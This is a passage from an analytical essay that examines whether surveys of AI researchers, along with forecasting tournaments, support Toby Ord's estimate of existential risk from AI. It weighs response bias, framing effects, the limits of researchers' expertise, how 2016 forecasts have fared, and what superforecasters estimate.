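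Her replies persuasively rebut the charge that the team would bias its results for money. But the organisers' affiliations could also affect who answers, even if the organisers are honest. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its alarm about AI. Each combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, and equal rates would not prove that the same kinds of people answered, because a logo could attract worried researchers and repel an equal number of sceptics. It is more reassuring that the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

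### The effect on Ord's two factors

Plausible response bias would do little to weaken the surveys' support for Ord's 50% chance that human-surpassing AI arrives within the century he considers. Correcting the 2023 survey for its missing Asian respondents would bring the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by about a year at most. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond, and that hidden bias could be larger. Suppose half the 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 75% chance of arriving by 2061 and the other half gave it 25%, which averages to the survey's 50%. If the first group had been twice as likely to answer, the average among everyone invited would be about 42% by 2061, well before Ord's century ends.

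If researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance were twice as likely as others to answer the 2023 survey, their true share was about 23% instead of 38%. The median would also fall further below Ord's 20% for the conditional risk. Ord did not take his 20% from the surveys, so this correction would only make him look more unusual among researchers.

The mean holds up better against Ord's combined figure of 10%. On the question with the 100-year limit, the mean was 14.4%. If the 59% of respondents who gave less than 10% averaged about 2.5%, a twofold bias would bring the true mean down to about 10%, and a threefold bias to about 8%.

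## Do framing effects, inconsistent answers and limited expertise discredit the surveys?

In 2016, Grace's team asked researchers in two ways when AI would surpass humans, and got answers 77 years apart. The forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Researchers asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans (full automation of labour) gave it a 50% chance only by 2138. Ord disclosed the second date in an endnote, where he warned that the estimate "may be quite unstable". Fodor cited the note as a sign that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when such AI will arrive.

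The two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues call the questions "logically similar". The forecast that machines could do every task after 45 years also conflicts with the answers about AI research, which is one of those tasks. Respondents who had studied in Europe expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers after about 80 years, and those who had studied in North America said about 124.

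One defence is that the questions really do differ. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), which criticises the institute's own panel of AI experts, points to the similar gap in Grace's 2023 results. One of the panel's authors replied that people can reasonably dispute whether "all tasks" means the same as "all occupations". For instance, a respondent might think that a machine could perform each of a priest's tasks without ever being a better priest than a human. Such cases probably don't account for a 77-year gap.

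The format of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who named dates for set probabilities expected HLMI about 30% sooner than those who gave probabilities for set dates, after allowing for differences in region, seniority and other traits. Someone with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way. Grace and her co-authors knew of no good reason to prefer one format, so they averaged the two. Forecasts also differed by 44 years between respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America, which suggests that the answers depended heavily on something other than technical knowledge.

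### The effect on Ord's calculation

These differences matter less to Ord's 10% than they seem to, because his estimate covers a whole century. To see how much they matter, we need the chance of arrival by 2120 under the later forecast. A simple assumption is that the chance is the same every year. If it reaches 50% after *T* years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is then 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*T*). For full automation, *T* is 122. The formula gives 11% after 20 years, close to the 10% in the survey, so it fits reasonably well. The year 2120 is 104 years after the survey, which gives:

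1 − 0.5^(104/122) ≈ 0.45, and 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, or 9%.

The same method gives a total for each of the other forecasts:

| Forecast in 2016 | Years until a 50% chance | Chance by 2120 | Total with Ord's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, studied in Asia | 30 | 91% | 18% |
| HLMI, all respondents | 45 | 80% | 16% |
| HLMI, studied in North America | 74 | 62% | 12% |
| Full automation, studied in Asia | 104 | 50% | 10% |
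| Full automation, all respondents | 122 | 45% | 9% |
| Full automation, studied in North America | 169 | 35% | 7% |

The HLMI totals are probably a little high, because some respondents thought HLMI might take centuries, and assuming a constant yearly chance understates that possibility. Even so, every total is well within the factor of three that Ord allowed himself. Fodor was right that the answers are inconsistent, and the field has not settled on 2061. But Ord needed only a rough probability for a hundred years, which the answers to either wording provide.

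Fodor could fairly reply that rough agreement between two bad forecasts is not evidence. Even if researchers had no idea when HLMI would arrive, their guesses might average close to even odds over a century. But this reply would not help his own case much, since he also settled on 50%.

### Can wording produce the risk estimates?

A long time span does not protect estimates of danger in the same way, and a change of format might change a small probability by a very large factor. The best-known example comes from a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 912 college graduates from the general public, though people often cite the report against surveys of AI researchers.

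When these graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, Karger's team first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The team then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes. For extinction caused by AI, it fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

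Grace responds to this result in her FAQ for AI Impacts, arguing that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them had meant tiny numbers. She adds that only one study has found the effect, and that nobody knows whether the new format produces better answers.

Her first argument is weaker than it looks. The graduates' median was 5% in one format and a tiny fraction of a percent in the other, so rounding can't explain the difference. They more likely had no settled estimate and let the format guide their answers. If AI researchers answer the same way, their 5% reflects very little real belief, either in that number or in a smaller one.

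Her last argument is stronger. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes is lower than the one in a million that Ord gives for asteroids and comets alone, a risk on which astronomers have good data, so the lower answers are no more believable than the higher ones. The experiment also changed both the format and the examples, and seeing examples such as lightning deaths and future presidents can make people think of very large numbers. A better test would give everyone the "1 in X" format and vary only the examples, with one group seeing dice rolls and shared birthdays.

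Nobody appears to have tried this on AI researchers. They are more used to probabilities than most graduates, and some had an opinion about AI risk before the survey. Grace notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest, which is some evidence that the 5% was not a careless first reaction. But many respondents had barely considered the question, and their answers could be as easily changed as the graduates' were.

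Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, complained to Scientific American that the 2023 survey asked about human extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Grace accepts part of this criticism, and notes that some respondents' written comments mentioned disasters other than extinction. A clearer question might help, but one that specified a single mechanism would measure only the risk from that mechanism. Ord's estimate covers many routes to catastrophe, so a broad question suits it better, even though it is harder to answer well.

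Other critics object to asking researchers for the probability of catastrophe at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the question treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In their own survey in mid-2024, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

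These results don't conflict with a median of 5%. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% also leaves out the 4% of answers about alignment and control and the 1% about human disempowerment, both close to Ord's concern. Probabilities hide disagreement only when a median is quoted alone, and Grace and her colleagues publish the full spread of answers, which shows very wide disagreement.

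O'Donovan's team have a point about false precision, because someone who thinks the question has no meaningful answer can't express that view as a percentage. But Ord's claim is itself a probability, so even a careful list of worries can't show whether it is too high.

### Are AI researchers the right people to ask?

Fodor's more basic objection was that AI researchers learn statistical and computational techniques for solving particular problems, not how to extrapolate technological trends or how earlier technologies developed. They also have no special knowledge of the limits of human ability. He saw no reason to think they could predict when a machine would teach high-school mathematics or serve as a political leader. AI researchers had also promised far too much in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s. If human-level AI required ideas that nobody had yet thought of, expertise in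 existing methods would be of limited use in predicting it.

Shah agreed that AI researchers are probably not great at predicting AI progress. But if he knew nothing about the subject and wanted a date, he would still ask them, because experts in extrapolation would need to talk to AI researchers to know which trends to extrapolate. He also thought it ridiculous to argue that the risk is low because the dates are unknowable.

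Grace and her co-authors had raised the same doubt in their 2016 survey, citing a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. But they also noted that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware has been surprisingly regular, and that averaging many forecasts usually works better than relying on one. They compared their results with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who put a nearly identical question to other specialists. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among his AI experts, 2065 among his roboticists and 2057 among Grace's respondents. Machine-learning researchers were therefore not unusual among technical people, although all three groups could share the same mistake.

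Shah's defence works for arrival dates but is much less convincing for estimates of the danger. Whether an AI could take control of human institutions depends on politics, security and economics as well as computer science. A researcher who builds image classifiers may know no more about this than an educated outsider.

Many researchers are also unfamiliar with the arguments for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, central to Ord's case, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, because these are useful for almost any goal. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe.

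People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, so their concern may have come before their knowledge. Someone who has studied the arguments and rejected them may also stop following the field. A link between knowledge and concern therefore doesn't show that researchers would worry more if they knew more. Field's survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited from a single fellowship. His most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. So no single group of experts knows most about both the technology and the danger, and a survey's results depend partly on which kind of expertise it samples.

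### How have the 2016 forecasts fared?

Grace's respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and ten years later we can check some of those predictions. Thirty-one people considered mathematical research, defined in the questionnaire as routinely proving theorems fit for top journals and choosing which theorems to prove. Their forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within about 43 years, by around 2059. Another 45 people considered the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and did not expect AI to match the best human entrants until around 2050.

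The Putnam forecast of 2050 now looks much too late. Within nine years of that forecast, in July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Olympiad is for school pupils and draws on less advanced mathematics than the Putnam, but its problems also demand original proofs. It is weaker evidence about research, because contestants don't choose the problems, which have known solutions.

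Experts' expectations seem to have moved as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. This forecast isn't directly comparable with the 2059 date, because substantially helping with one famous problem is different from routinely proving theorems alone, but it suggests much more optimism about AI and mathematics than the 2016 respondents had.

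One early success does not prove a forecast wrong. If the chance is the same every year, the Putnam forecast implies a 19% chance of success within the first ten years. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but none could by then. Judging from these few cases, they seem to have underestimated progress in reasoning and overestimated it in robotics.

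HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as folding shirts, so the advances in mathematics do not show that 2061 is too late. Those advances matter more for Ord's argument, because an AI that could out-plan humanity might not need physical skills. Fodor's examples from earlier decades were all of researchers promising too much. In the recent errors most relevant to Ord's scenario, researchers expected too little progress, and if anything these errors suggest that Ord's 50% is low.

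### Would better forecasters give a different answer?

If AI researchers are poor forecasters, one remedy is to ask people with a proven record of accurate predictions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 such people, known as superforecasters, and 89 specialists in AI and other risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, changed neither group's views much.

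Ord's definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, so both figures would probably be higher on his definition. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, gave 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Ord's 10% is half the concerned group's figure and about 80 times the sceptics' figure.

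The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their doubts seriously, but they earned it mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a few years. On AI, they have done worse than the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-level result it achieved at the 2025 Olympiad, while specialists gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

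This does not show that the specialists are right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. More importantly, participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than those who did badly. The specialists' 3% is also not fully independent of Ord's one in ten, because the tournament's background material listed his figure among earlier estimates.

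Experts and superforecasters now largely agree on arrival dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the institute's panel said in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. This milestone is easier than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, but it is close to what Ord had in mind, and 80% is well above his 50%.

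Superforecasters estimate a much lower risk than Ord even when they assume that advanced AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, assuming that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070 more than quadrupled their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, but only to 1%. If the chance of arrival were 80%, the total risk of extinction would be about 0.8%, while Ord's conditional risk of 20% would make the total risk of existential catastrophe 16%.
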